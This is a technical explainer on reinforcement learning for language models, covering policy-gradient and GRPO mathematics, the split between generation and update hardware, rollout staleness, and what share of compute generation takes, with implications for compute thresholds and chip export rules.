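# Training and inference in reinforcement learning: where the line falls and how rules and monitors handle it

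## Training, inference and the reinforcement-learning loop

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed recipe (the architecture) for combining those numbers with a piece of text. In inference, a computer follows the recipe to produce an output and leaves the parameters unchanged. In training, the computer also changes the parameters, a little at a time, so that the outputs improve by some measure. The two are easy to distinguish when a developer trains a model on existing text. Reinforcement learning is a training method that mixes them. The model generates answers, something scores the answers, and the scores guide the changes to the parameters, so much of the work in such a training run is inference.

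*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations needed to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. It measures an amount of work, but people often confuse it with a chip's speed. Their example is an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the chip would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

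### Forward pass, backward pass, optimizer step

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a forward pass the tokens go through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its own grid of parameters, and the last one yields a probability for every possible next token. To generate an answer, the computer draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand passes, one after the other. (The computer stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so each pass has to process only the newest one.)

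One update to the parameters consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer step. The loss is a single number that is high when the forward pass produced a bad output. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and calculates, for every parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly. Together, these slopes are called the gradient. The optimizer step then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate scales that distance.

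Inference needs only the forward pass, because producing an answer doesn't require knowing how it would change if the parameters were slightly different. Skipping the backward pass saves memory as well as arithmetic. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a model with frozen parameters needs no gradients and no optimizer state (the running averages that the common optimizer Adam keeps for each parameter). An update must also keep every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass uses them, whereas a forward-only computation can overwrite them as it goes. Generation still needs memory to store results for earlier tokens, and this grows with the length of the answer.

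### What one token costs

The standard approximations for compute come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They apply to dense models, which use all N of their parameters for every token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass takes about twice that.

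The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes two gradients for each layer. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, gives the count for a layer with n parameters. The forward multiplication takes 2n operations. The backward pass takes 2n for the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which is passed to the layer below, and another 2n for the gradient with respect to the layer's parameters, which the optimizer uses. The following figures are totals across all layers, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the example.

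| Computation | FLOP per token | With 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2N | 140 billion |
| Backward pass | 4N | 280 billion |
| Forward and backward pass together | 6N | 420 billion |

The usual estimate of compute for a whole training run is 6N times the number of training tokens. It omits the optimizer step, which adds little because it happens only once per batch. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of about half a million tokens, so the step's handful of operations per parameter is negligible compared with six per parameter for every token.

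A more important omission is the part of the attention mechanism whose compute grows with the length of the text. (Attention is the part of each layer that relates a token to the earlier ones.) Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts were mostly 1,024 tokens long. Reinforcement-learning runs now allow far longer rollouts, a rollout being one answer or one sequence of agent actions that the model generates. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes one run with a limit of 128,000 tokens. At that length, for a model with layers 8,192 numbers wide, the formula of Kaplan and colleagues makes the neglected term about a third larger than 2N. The backward pass still takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass, even where the approximations give the wrong absolute figures.

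Many training systems also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this extra forward pass, which brings the total to the equivalent of four forward passes, or 8N operations, per token. That is a third more than the mathematics requires, so the total depends on whether recomputed operations are counted. In a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its parameters, N must be the number of parameters active for that token.

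### One round of reinforcement learning

Besta and colleagues reduce the method to a loop of three stages: generation, assessment and training. Each round begins with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems. The current model generates several rollouts for each prompt, which differ because it samples tokens at random. Each rollout then gets a score. A short program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on code. Where no program can judge quality, developers often use a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number. A training update then makes the higher-scoring rollouts more likely, and the updated model generates the next round's rollouts.

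Much of the literature on these systems uses "inference" to mean only the scoring stage. Besta and colleagues call that stage "assessment" instead because generation is inference too, and a reward model that scores an answer also runs forward passes.

How does a score turn into a change of parameters? Nobody has supplied a correct solution to imitate, and the result of a software test has no slope for a backward pass to follow. The policy gradient gets around this ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). Write θ for the parameters, π(y | x; θ) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with y, and R(y) for the score of y. The goal is to raise the expected score, J(θ), which is the sum over all possible answers of π(y | x; θ) · R(y). Only π depends on the parameters. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of the whole sum becomes

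∇J(θ) = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x; θ) ]

where E stands for the average over answers that the model itself generates. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the full derivation. The score has become a plain multiplier, so it needs no slope. The price is that average. Nobody can add up all possible answers, so the training system has to estimate it from a sample, and drawing the sample means running inference.

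Raw scores make for a noisy estimate. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline and use the difference, called the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the particular answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇ log π alone is zero (the probabilities have to add up to one, so they can't all rise). With A for the advantage, and the answer split into its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the expression reads

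∇J(θ) = E[ A(y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ) ]

and the update is θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), with α the learning rate.

Algorithms differ in how they obtain the baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional model to predict it, usually about the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that model and uses the average score of all rollouts for the same prompt. According to Chen and colleagues, most open-weight models are now trained with some variant of GRPO.

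Take one prompt with four rollouts that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The group's average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, and the estimated gradient is

¼ [ 0.5 ∇ log π(y₁) − 0.5 ∇ log π(y₂) − 0.5 ∇ log π(y₃) + 0.5 ∇ log π(y₄) ]

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. That is 0.5 here, so the advantages become +1, −1, −1 and +1, which doubles the step without changing its direction.

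The change in probabilities can be worked out for a model with a single parameter z that answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 0, p is one half, and the slope of log π with respect to z is 0.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Without the division, each of the four products equals 0.25, and so does their average. A learning rate of 1 therefore moves z to 0.25 and raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to about 56%. Real models have billions of parameters and are trained in far smaller steps. The learning rate in *DeepSeekMath* was one millionth.

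This scheme gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution becomes more likely along with the steps that mattered. Only comparison over many rollouts can separate the two. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 as the usual number, and 64 for hard tasks such as writing low-level GPU code.

If all four rollouts had scored 1, or all four had scored 0, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. This is common. In a run that Chen and colleagues carried out with the open model GLM-5 on coding tasks, every rollout in the group passed for 55% of the problems on average. Generating those rollouts took the full amount of compute, but they didn't change any of the model's parameters.

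The average in the formula runs over answers from the current parameters. Once an update changes those parameters, the remaining rollouts come from a slightly different model. PPO and GRPO compensate by weighting each token with the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and they remove the incentive to push that ratio far from 1. According to the textbook, one to four gradient steps per batch of rollouts is common practice. Tolerating slightly old rollouts also makes it practical to run generation and updates at the same time on separate chips.

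### Pre-training, where the text already exists

Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, has no generation stage. Kaplan and colleagues trained on 20.3 million documents scraped from the web, about 23 billion tokens. Because the text already contains the correct next token at every position, one forward pass can process all positions of a passage in parallel. A backward pass follows, and the 6N rule covers the compute for both. In reinforcement learning, as Chen and colleagues note, the dataset contains only the prompts, and the system has to produce the rest.

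Imitation training and reinforcement learning update a model in similar ways. *DeepSeekMath* puts several training methods into one general form, in which each token contributes ∇ log π times a coefficient. The coefficient is 1 at every token when the model imitates given text, and depends mainly on the advantage in GRPO. The methods also differ in where the text comes from.

Some developers generate all the answers first and then train on them as if they were scraped text. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the starting model produces the answers, a filter keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those. *DeepSeekMath* compared this with a version that draws fresh answers from the current model throughout training, using a model of 1.3 billion parameters. The two did about equally well early on, but fresh answers worked clearly better later, when the trained model had become less like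 the one that wrote the old answers. This gives developers a reason to keep generation inside the loop. Generating answers beforehand still requires inference, but it happens earlier, possibly in another building, and the training run that follows looks like ordinary training on existing text.

Generating a rollout takes about 2N FLOP per token, whether a user reads it or a program scores it. If the rollout enters an update, the update runs its own forward pass over all the tokens at once and then a backward pass. If the system discards the rollout, no further computation follows. There are arguments for and against counting the generation as training. No parameters change while it runs, but the policy gradient is an average over such rollouts, so there would be no update to compute without them.

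In 2024, whether reinforcement-learning rollouts counted as training or inference made little difference to a model's total training compute. Heim and Koessler put the compute for fine-tuning at usually around 1% of that for pre-training. Reinforcement learning has grown a great deal since then. Besta and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it used ten times more compute for this stage in developing its reasoning model o3. Lawmakers who attach duties to an amount of training compute need a rule for what counts towards it. Anyone who must check what a data centre is doing also needs a way to tell training from inference, because chips that produce rollouts run the same forward pass as chips that answer customers.

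## How generation and updates are split across hardware

A developer can run generation and updates on the same chips or on separate ones. When they are separate, the chips that produce rollouts are the generation hardware, and the chips that compute updates from the scored rollouts are the update hardware. Separate pools have become common in large runs, mainly because the two stages put different demands on a chip.

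### Memory bandwidth and arithmetic

To generate one token, a chip must read every parameter of the model from memory but perform only two operations with each. For a model with 14 billion parameters, at two bytes each, it reads 28 gigabytes and performs 28 billion operations. Nvidia's H800 chip can read 3.35 terabytes and perform 989.5 trillion operations per second, so the reading takes about 8 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.03 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads its memory) therefore limits generation, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

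Generating many rollouts at once reduces the waste, since the chip can read each parameter once and use it for the whole batch. On the figures above, an H800 would need a batch of about 300 rollouts for the arithmetic to take as long as reading the parameters. Such batches are hard to sustain when rollouts are long, because the chip also has to store and read intermediate results for each rollout's earlier tokens, and because the batch shrinks as the shorter rollouts finish.

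An update processes all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel, so the chip does far more arithmetic for each parameter it reads than when it generates tokens one at a time, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. The same is true of prefill, the part of inference in which the model processes the text it was given, also in parallel, before writing anything. Decoding is the token-by-token writing that follows. A rollout for a math problem with a long solution is almost entirely decoding. An agent that takes 50 short turns in a software environment has to process new output after every turn, so prefill makes up much more of its rollout.

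*ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a training system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, measured how much this matters on two Nvidia chips. The H20 has about 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but more memory and more bandwidth.

| | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 148 trillion | 989.5 trillion |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
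| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Relative cost | 1.00 | 2.85 |

One experiment compared rollout times for an 8-billion-parameter model on two H800s and on six H20s, which cost roughly the same. The six H20s have about 3.6 times the bandwidth of the two H800s but less than half the arithmetic speed. On FrozenLake, a game with 20 to 100 turns and a lot of prefill, the H800s took as little as 0.53 times as long as the H20s. On mathematics tasks with fewer than five turns, the H20s were faster, taking 0.49 to 0.79 times as long as the H800s.

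*AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the same chips by cost per token, using rental prices of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20. Generating a token was 2.72 times cheaper on the H20, while training on a token was 3.12 times cheaper on the H800.

These results matter for any export rule that allows a slower chip through because it is suited only to inference. Generation is inference, so a buyer with many H20s and a few H800s can use nearly all of them in one reinforcement-learning run. H20s can also compute updates, though more slowly. Yan and colleagues tested one setup that used only H20s, 88 of them, and it could do both jobs. A mix of 24 H800s and 24 H20s on about the same budget cut the training time by a factor of at least 1.49 compared with either chip alone.

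The H20 is a weaker substitute for the H800 when the model trains as an agent. Gao and colleagues kept 32 H800s for updates and compared three generation pools of about equal cost: 72 H800s, 208 H20s, and a mix of 64 H800s and 24 H20s. The mix was 1.12 to 1.37 times faster than the H800s alone and 1.30 to 1.68 times faster than the H20s alone. A cap on arithmetic speed would make agent training slower and more expensive because it would slow both updates and prefill. It would have much less effect on a run that consists of long written solutions.

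### Colocated chips and separate pools

In a colocated system, the same chips do both jobs in turn. They first generate a full batch of rollouts with an inference engine, the same kind of software that runs models for customers. After scoring, the system clears the engine's working data from the chips, loads the gradients and the optimizer state, computes the update and loads the new parameters into the engine. No data has to move between separate pools of chips, but the switch takes time. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on an open-source training system, found that for a model with 30 billion parameters, moving the trainer's data off the chips took 24 seconds and bringing it back took 8.9. Keeping the optimizer state on disk cut these times to 5.2 and 1.3 seconds.

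The chips lose more time waiting for the slowest rollouts. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Part II*, the paper on Alibaba's system ROLL Flash, that the longest answers can be more than 20 times the median length. Updates can't start until those answers are complete, and most chips run out of work before then. Buying more chips barely helps, since the tokens of one rollout still have to be generated one after another.

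*OrchestrRL* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with 72 H800s split into two separate pools. Forty of the chips generated rollouts, using five copies of the model spread over eight chips each. The other 32 computed updates, using two copies spread over 16 chips each.

If these two pools took turns, the generation hardware would produce a batch of rollouts and send it to the update hardware, along with the scores and the probability the model gave each sampled token. The update hardware would compute new parameters from the batch and send them back. One pool would always be waiting for the other. Generation took 1.49 times as long as updates in this setup, so the generation hardware would be busy for about 60% of each round and the update hardware for about 40%. Half of all chip time would be idle, even before counting the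 transfers.

Tan and colleagues instead ran both pools at the same time. While the update hardware works on one batch, the generation hardware produces the next, using parameters that are one update old. Each round lasts as long as the slower of the two stages. By the same arithmetic, the generation hardware never stops, the update hardware is busy two thirds of the time, and each round takes 40% less time than when the pools take turns.

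Traffic in this layout is very uneven. Chips in the generation pool exchange data almost constantly (the median gap was under half a millisecond), but only within their own group of eight. The update hardware also has to combine gradients across its two copies of the model. It sends new parameters to the generation pool in bursts seconds or more apart, and the generation pool sends back finished rollouts in small messages.

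Sending weights to the generation hardware takes far more data than sending rollouts back to the trainer. Gao and colleagues put a 32-billion-parameter model at 61 gigabytes. A rollout of 32,000 tokens, with four bytes for each token and four for its probability, takes about a quarter of a megabyte, so 512 of them take less than 0.2 gigabytes. Rollouts can be larger if the model is a mixture of experts. Miles can record which experts processed each token so that the trainer can use the same ones, and RadixArk estimates that this adds roughly 60 megabytes to a 32,000-token rollout.

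### Refreshing the parameters

Running both stages at once raises a practical problem, which is how to give the generation hardware new parameters while it is in the middle of thousands of rollouts. Gao and colleagues do it in six steps:

1. The trainer waits until a buffer holds enough scored rollouts for a batch.
2. The system pauses generation but keeps the unfinished rollouts.
3. The inference engines load the newest parameters.
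4. Generation resumes.
5. The engines recompute the intermediate results of the unfinished rollouts under the new parameters and continue writing from where they stopped.
6. In parallel with this, the update hardware trains on the batch from the first step.

A single rollout can therefore come from several versions of the model, with its opening written by one and its ending by another.

The generation and update pools sat in different clusters connected by ordinary Ethernet. For the 32-billion-parameter model, waiting for the whole parameter transfer would have stopped generation for 157 seconds at every refresh. Moving the parameters in the background reduced the pause to 9.6 seconds.

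RadixArk reports similar savings with a different method. In the usual method, every generation chip receives a copy of everything, and refreshing a 744-billion-parameter model took 58 seconds. When each update chip wrote only the pieces that a particular generation chip needed, directly into its memory, the refresh took 8.5 seconds. Miles has a third method that sends only the bytes that have changed since the last version. This method needs only storage that both sides can reach, not a fast link.

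Miles is also the most loosely coupled of these systems. Its generation hardware never waits for a batch to finish. Each completed rollout frees a place for a new one, finished groups of rollouts go into a buffer, and the trainer takes whatever is ready. In RadixArk's demonstration run, 64 Nvidia GB300 chips trained the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2 on command-line tasks, with 32 chips for each stage. The median step took 263 seconds. Up to 128 rollouts could be in progress at once, and the model was writing about 90 to 100 of them at any moment, while others waited for a tool to respond. RadixArk doesn't report how much faster this was than taking turns. Other developers do publish such comparisons:

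| System | Setup | Largest reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROLLART, Gao and colleagues | Updates on H800s, generation on H800s and H20s | 2.05 times shorter steps | The same loop taking turns, on H800s only |
| ROLL Flash, Lu and colleagues | Two pools running at once | 2.24 times the speed on problems with checkable answers, 2.72 times on agent tasks | Taking turns on the same number of chips |
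| AReaL-Hex, Yan and colleagues | Updates and generation shared out over H800s and H20s | 1.50 times the throughput | Two pools of a single chip type on the same budget |
| OrchestrRL, Tan and colleagues | Two pools of H800s that change how they divide the model during a batch | 1.42 times the throughput | The same pools with a fixed division |

These gains are measured against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Most also combine several improvements. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 3.22 times the throughput of an existing framework on Huawei's Ascend chips, but its new scheduling method accounts for only a 10.9% cut in the time per round. Gao and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of running both stages at once. They first gave the turn-taking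 version all the other common optimisations, and letting the stages overlap then added a factor of 1.31 to 1.47.

Even then, some chips sit idle. Gao and colleagues describe a production run on more than 3,000 chips, with five generation chips for every update chip. The update chips still spent up to 62% of a round waiting for rollouts. If generation instead runs ahead of training, finished rollouts pile up in the buffer and may be too old to use by the time the trainer gets to them.

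### Staleness

The staleness of a rollout is the number of updates between the parameters that produced it and the newest ones. Developers have to decide how much of it to allow. Lu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the time per round that shows what they gain from allowing more:

T ≤ (N/K) · (g + u) + L/(α + 1)

Here N is the number of rollouts per round, K the number of chips, g the average time to generate one rollout, u the average time to train on one, L the time for the longest rollout, and α the permitted staleness. The formula assumes that each rollout enters one update and that the developer has divided the chips well between the pools. Only the last term depends on α. Permitting more staleness spreads the delay from the slowest rollouts over more rounds.

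With 256 rollouts on 64 chips, an average rollout that takes 60 seconds to generate and 30 to train on, and a longest rollout of 600 seconds, the bound is 960 seconds with no staleness, 660 with a staleness of one and 560 with two. Raising the limit to eight only lowers the bound to 427 seconds. The gains also level off in the paper's experiments. In one setup with 40 chips, allowing a staleness of one raised throughput by 28% and a staleness of two raised it by 64%, but higher limits brought no further gain.

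The cost of staleness is a larger mismatch between the model that wrote the rollouts and the one in training. The standard correction is the weighting that PPO and GRPO already use, by new probability over old. For a whole answer, this importance ratio is

r = π(y | x; θ_new) / π(y | x; θ_old)

Suppose the old model answered correctly half the time and the current one does so 80% of the time. Ten old rollouts contain, on average, five correct answers and five wrong ones. The ratio of current to old probability is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a correct answer and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a wrong one. Weighted by these ratios, the five correct answers count as 8 and the five wrong ones as 2, which is the mix the current model would have produced.

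This is exact on average, but not necessarily in a small sample. If the old model gave an answer 1% of the time and the new one gives it 30% of the time, the ratio is 30. Most small batches won't contain that answer, and in a batch that does, each rollout with that answer counts as thirty. The problem gets worse with longer answers, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A thousand tokens that are each 1% more likely under the new model give a ratio of about 21,000.

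Systems therefore use an approximation. Miles applies the ratio to each token separately and caps it at 2 by default, so no token's weight is more than doubled. It can also drop tokens above the cap. Either choice reduces the noise but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected.

The ratio can differ from 1 even when the rollout is fresh. The inference engine and the trainer use different low-level code and often different number formats, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token with the same parameters. RadixArk eliminated the difference for two small models by making both sides compute identically, but this slowed generation.

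### How old a rollout can be

Published results differ on how much staleness is safe. Gao and colleagues chose a limit of one. With a limit of two, their model improved faster at first but took slightly longer to reach the target score. Lu and colleagues found no clear drop in performance at limits of two or even eight. Compared with synchronous training, their 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better on two mathematics benchmarks and slightly worse on a third.

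Training does suffer at higher staleness. *GAC* (2026) tested a staleness of 16, where ordinary GRPO lost accuracy. Two methods designed for old rollouts still finished four to five points below synchronous training on an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper's method, which controls how gradients align, scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. At a staleness of 32, ordinary GRPO collapsed, while the paper's method remained stable.

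Apart from the risk of collapse, learning is slower early in training when the system admits older rollouts, according to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026). The paper also separates staleness that builds up while the model is writing a rollout from staleness that builds up while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. A long rollout can already be several updates old when it is finished, so shortening the queue solves only part of the problem.

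Counting updates may be the wrong measure. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, point out that the gap between the old and new model also depends on how far each update moves the parameters. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters while varying the learning rate η and the number of updates S between refreshes. Training stayed stable as long as S · η was below a roughly constant threshold. If a run is barely stable with a refresh every 8 updates, refreshing every 16 requires about half the learning rate.

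This could explain part of the disagreement above, since a staleness of eight with small steps may be milder than a staleness of two with large ones. It also means a developer can update the weights on the generation hardware less often by accepting slower learning. However, in the runs that did collapse, a lower learning rate delayed the collapse in proportion, so a run can look healthy for a long time and still fail. These runs used a version of GRPO that already included the importance ratio with the usual clipping, so the ratio alone doesn't prevent collapse.

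### Generation on distant machines

If rollouts can be a few updates old, the generation hardware doesn't have to be near the update hardware. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested this in *INTELLECT-2* with a 32-billion-parameter model. They ran the updates on trusted, centralised machines and let volunteers anywhere in the world generate the rollouts. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run, and consumer graphics cards were enough. The volunteers' machines supplied most of the compute.

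For each new version of the model, the trainer sent the parameters to relay servers, and the volunteers' machines downloaded them in pieces. The machines then queried a central server to find out which training step still needed rollouts, generated some, and sent them back as files. The relay servers kept only the last five versions to avoid filling their disks. This had little downside, because rollouts from outdated versions were usually rejected anyway. Because the volunteers were strangers, separate machines also had to check that each rollout came from the right model.

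A model of this size takes more than eight minutes to download at one gigabit per second, which is too long for the update hardware to wait. In *INTELLECT-2*, generation and training continued during the download. The trainer also recalculated the token probabilities with its own parameters at the start of each step instead of using the volunteers' values. This is simpler, but it means that the ratio in that run didn't correct for the age of the rollouts.

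Jaghouar and colleagues report that the resulting model improved on QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model of the same size. One run from 2025 doesn't show that the approach would work for the largest models, which have over twenty times as many parameters to send out at every refresh. Updates need chips that exchange data many times within each step, so these systems keep the update hardware together. Each copy of the model that generates rollouts can work alone between refreshes, so it can be in the next building or on another continent.

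### What generation shares with serving

A pool that produces rollouts has much in common with one that answers customers, and the two can use the same inference engine. Miles uses SGLang and ROLLART uses vLLM, both standard engines for serving models. Miles also uses SGLang's system for distributing requests among chips. Before every refresh, the Miles trainer converts the parameters into the names and layout that SGLang uses for any published model. In the GLM-5.2 run, the generation hardware held the parameters in a compact 8-bit format to save memory and time, while the trainer worked with 16-bit numbers. The chips can also be the same, and the H20's cost advantage in decoding applies equally to chatbots and rollouts.

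Parts of the loop can run on a shared inference service. A reward model keeps the same parameters throughout the run, so the service doesn't need to load new weights. Gao and colleagues moved their reward model from dedicated chips to Alibaba's general computing platform, where other jobs could use the capacity between batches, and utilisation rose from 6% to 88%.

Companies run the pool somewhat differently for training than for serving customers. When serving customers, they try to keep the wait for the first word short. In training, as Tan and colleagues note, only the time to finish the whole batch matters. Training also requires several answers to each prompt. Neither difference is fundamental, since many customers run large batches overnight or request several answers at once.

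Its connection to a trainer sets generation hardware apart from hardware that serves customers. New parameters arrive after every update or every few updates, which meant every few minutes in the GLM-5.2 run. A model that serves customers can keep the same parameters until the developer releases a new version. The rollouts go back to the update hardware with their scores, and often with the probability of every token, which ordinary customers don't need. For now, this connection also limits which machines can take part. Miles has to load new parameters into each engine itself, and it can't yet use an outside inference service that hides its machines behind a single address. RadixArk's documentation lists support for such services as forthcoming.

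## How much of the compute is generation

Generation can make up anywhere from a quarter to more than nine tenths of the compute in a reinforcement-learning run. The figure depends on what share of the rollouts the trainer uses and on whether one counts operations or chip time. Both units matter because legal compute thresholds are set in FLOP, while someone monitoring a data centre sees how many chips are running and for how long.

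### Counting operations

In a hypothetical run, a developer trains a dense model with N = 100 billion parameters on 10 million prompts. For each prompt, the model generates 16 rollouts of 5,000 tokens, for a total of 160 million rollouts and 8 × 10¹¹ tokens. Generation takes 2N FLOP per token, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in total. If every rollout is used in one update, the updates take 6N FLOP per token, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so generation accounts for 25% of the run's FLOP.

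*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same accounting to compare training methods, with 8N FLOP per token for a rollout that the model generates and then trains on. One method combines seven of the model's own rollouts with one ready-made expert solution, which takes only 6N per token because the model doesn't have to generate it. Generation's share of the compute therefore falls to about 21%. The three-to-one ratio of training to inference compute also holds for very long rollouts, because the attention term in the formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, is also three times as large in training as in inference.

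Now suppose the developer updates on only one rollout in ten. Generation still takes 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but the updates take only 4.8 × 10²², and generation's share rises to 77%. More generally, let k be the number of tokens that go through an update for every token generated. Then

generation's share of FLOP = 2N / (2N + 6N · k) = 1 / (1 + 3k)

Generation accounts for half of the run's operations when 3k = 1, which means the developer trains on one rollout in three. If the developer discards more than two thirds of the rollouts, generation accounts for most of the operations. If the developer trains twice on every rollout, k = 2 and generation's share is 14%.

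Discarding rollouts instead of training on them raises generation's share of the compute but lowers the total, in this example from 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If a law excluded the compute used to generate discarded rollouts, only 6.4 × 10²² FLOP would count.

Real systems differ in how many rollouts they keep, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one that kept all of them. In the run that produced R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, the system generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512 and trained on each batch once, so k = 1.

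Two of the runs by Chen and colleagues were close to the break-even point. One trained the open model Qwen3-235B on coding tasks. The system started more rollouts than it needed and dropped the unfinished ones as soon as a batch was full, discarding 60% of its rollouts. If the dropped rollouts were as long on average as the others, generation took about 45% of the FLOP. They may have been shorter, since the system cut them off, or longer, since slow rollouts were more likely to be unfinished. The other run, GLM-5, filtered out the 55% of problems that gave no training signal, so k was at most 0.45 and generation took at least 43% of the FLOP.

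### From operations to chip-hours

A chip never sustains its rated speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that goes into the model's arithmetic, and it is lower in generation than in training because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Chip time equals FLOP divided by the product of rated speed and utilisation.

Assume a utilisation of 10% in generation and 40% in updates, on Nvidia H100 chips rated at 989 trillion operations per second. With every rollout kept, generation in the invented run takes about 449,000 chip-hours and updates take 337,000. The 25% of FLOP has become 57% of chip time. With one rollout in ten kept, generation takes 93%. Writing u_g and u_t for the two utilisations, and assuming the same chip for both stages, the formula becomes

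generation's share of chip time = 1 / (1 + 3k · u_g / u_t)

So if every rollout is used in one update, generation still takes more than half of the chip time when its utilisation is less than a third of the trainer's.

The 10% and 40% are assumptions, and measured values vary widely. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured 3.28% to 9.95% for inference on an H100. Its models process audio as well as text, and the lowest value is for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, so these figures are only a rough guide to rollouts from a large language model. For ordinary pre-training on H100s, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56%. The AI developer Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), gives 21% for pre-training its model Beam on Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The trainer in the Qwen3-235B run of Chen and colleagues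 reached 10.5%, partly because they accepted a less efficient trainer to speed up generation.

| Utilisation in generation | Utilisation in updates | Generation's share of chip time, all rollouts kept | One in ten kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (assumed) | 40% (assumed) | 57% | 93% |
| 9.95% | 56% (pre-training, H100) | 65% | 95% |
| 9.95% | 21% (pre-training, GB300) | 41% | 88% |
| 9.95% | 10.5% (reinforcement learning, H200) | 26% | 78% |

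These rows combine figures from different models and chips, so they only indicate the range. An inefficient trainer can bring generation's share of chip time back down to nearly 25% if the developer keeps every rollout. If the developer discards most of them, generation takes up most of the chip time whatever the utilisation.

Measuring both stages in the same run would be better, but the usual tools don't do this. *Planner-R1* (2025) says that the utilisation figure from verl, a widely used training framework, covers only the updates, and leaves a precise count for generation to future work. The metric in *ThunderSync* (2026) also omits the operations used for rollouts, but it includes the time the trainer spends waiting for them. The two figures therefore can't be compared directly, and neither shows how the FLOP were divided between generation and updates.

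### Measured shares of time

Measurements of time are easier to find. *History Rhymes* (2025), a paper on the RhymeRL training system, reports that with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. If those systems trained once on every rollout and ran no other passes, 91% would mean that the chips were about thirty times less efficient in generation than in updates, far more than the assumed factor of four. Much of the difference comes from chips sitting idle until the longest rollouts finish.

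Generation can take a smaller share of the time in agent training, because the model spends part of each rollout waiting for its tools. Gao and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter model on software-engineering tasks, alternating between generation and training on 32 H800s. An average step took 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, training 23% and starting the software environments 15%. Steps in which environments failed averaged 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78% of the rollout time in those steps. They conclude that generation doesn't dominate agent training overwhelmingly, as is usually assumed. Counting only generation and training, generation still accounts for 70% of the time.

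When generation and training run on separate chips, the size of each pool is another possible measure of generation's share of the compute. Chen and colleagues give the pool sizes for four runs on coding tasks, along with the time the trainer spent waiting. The last column below is calculated from these figures, assuming the generation chips were always busy.

| Model and chips | Generation chips | Update chips | Generation's share of chips | Time the trainer waited | Generation's share of busy chip time |
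|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version, H200 | 192 | 64 | 75% | 30% | 81% |
| GLM-5, H200 | 128 | 128 | 50% | 74% | 79% |
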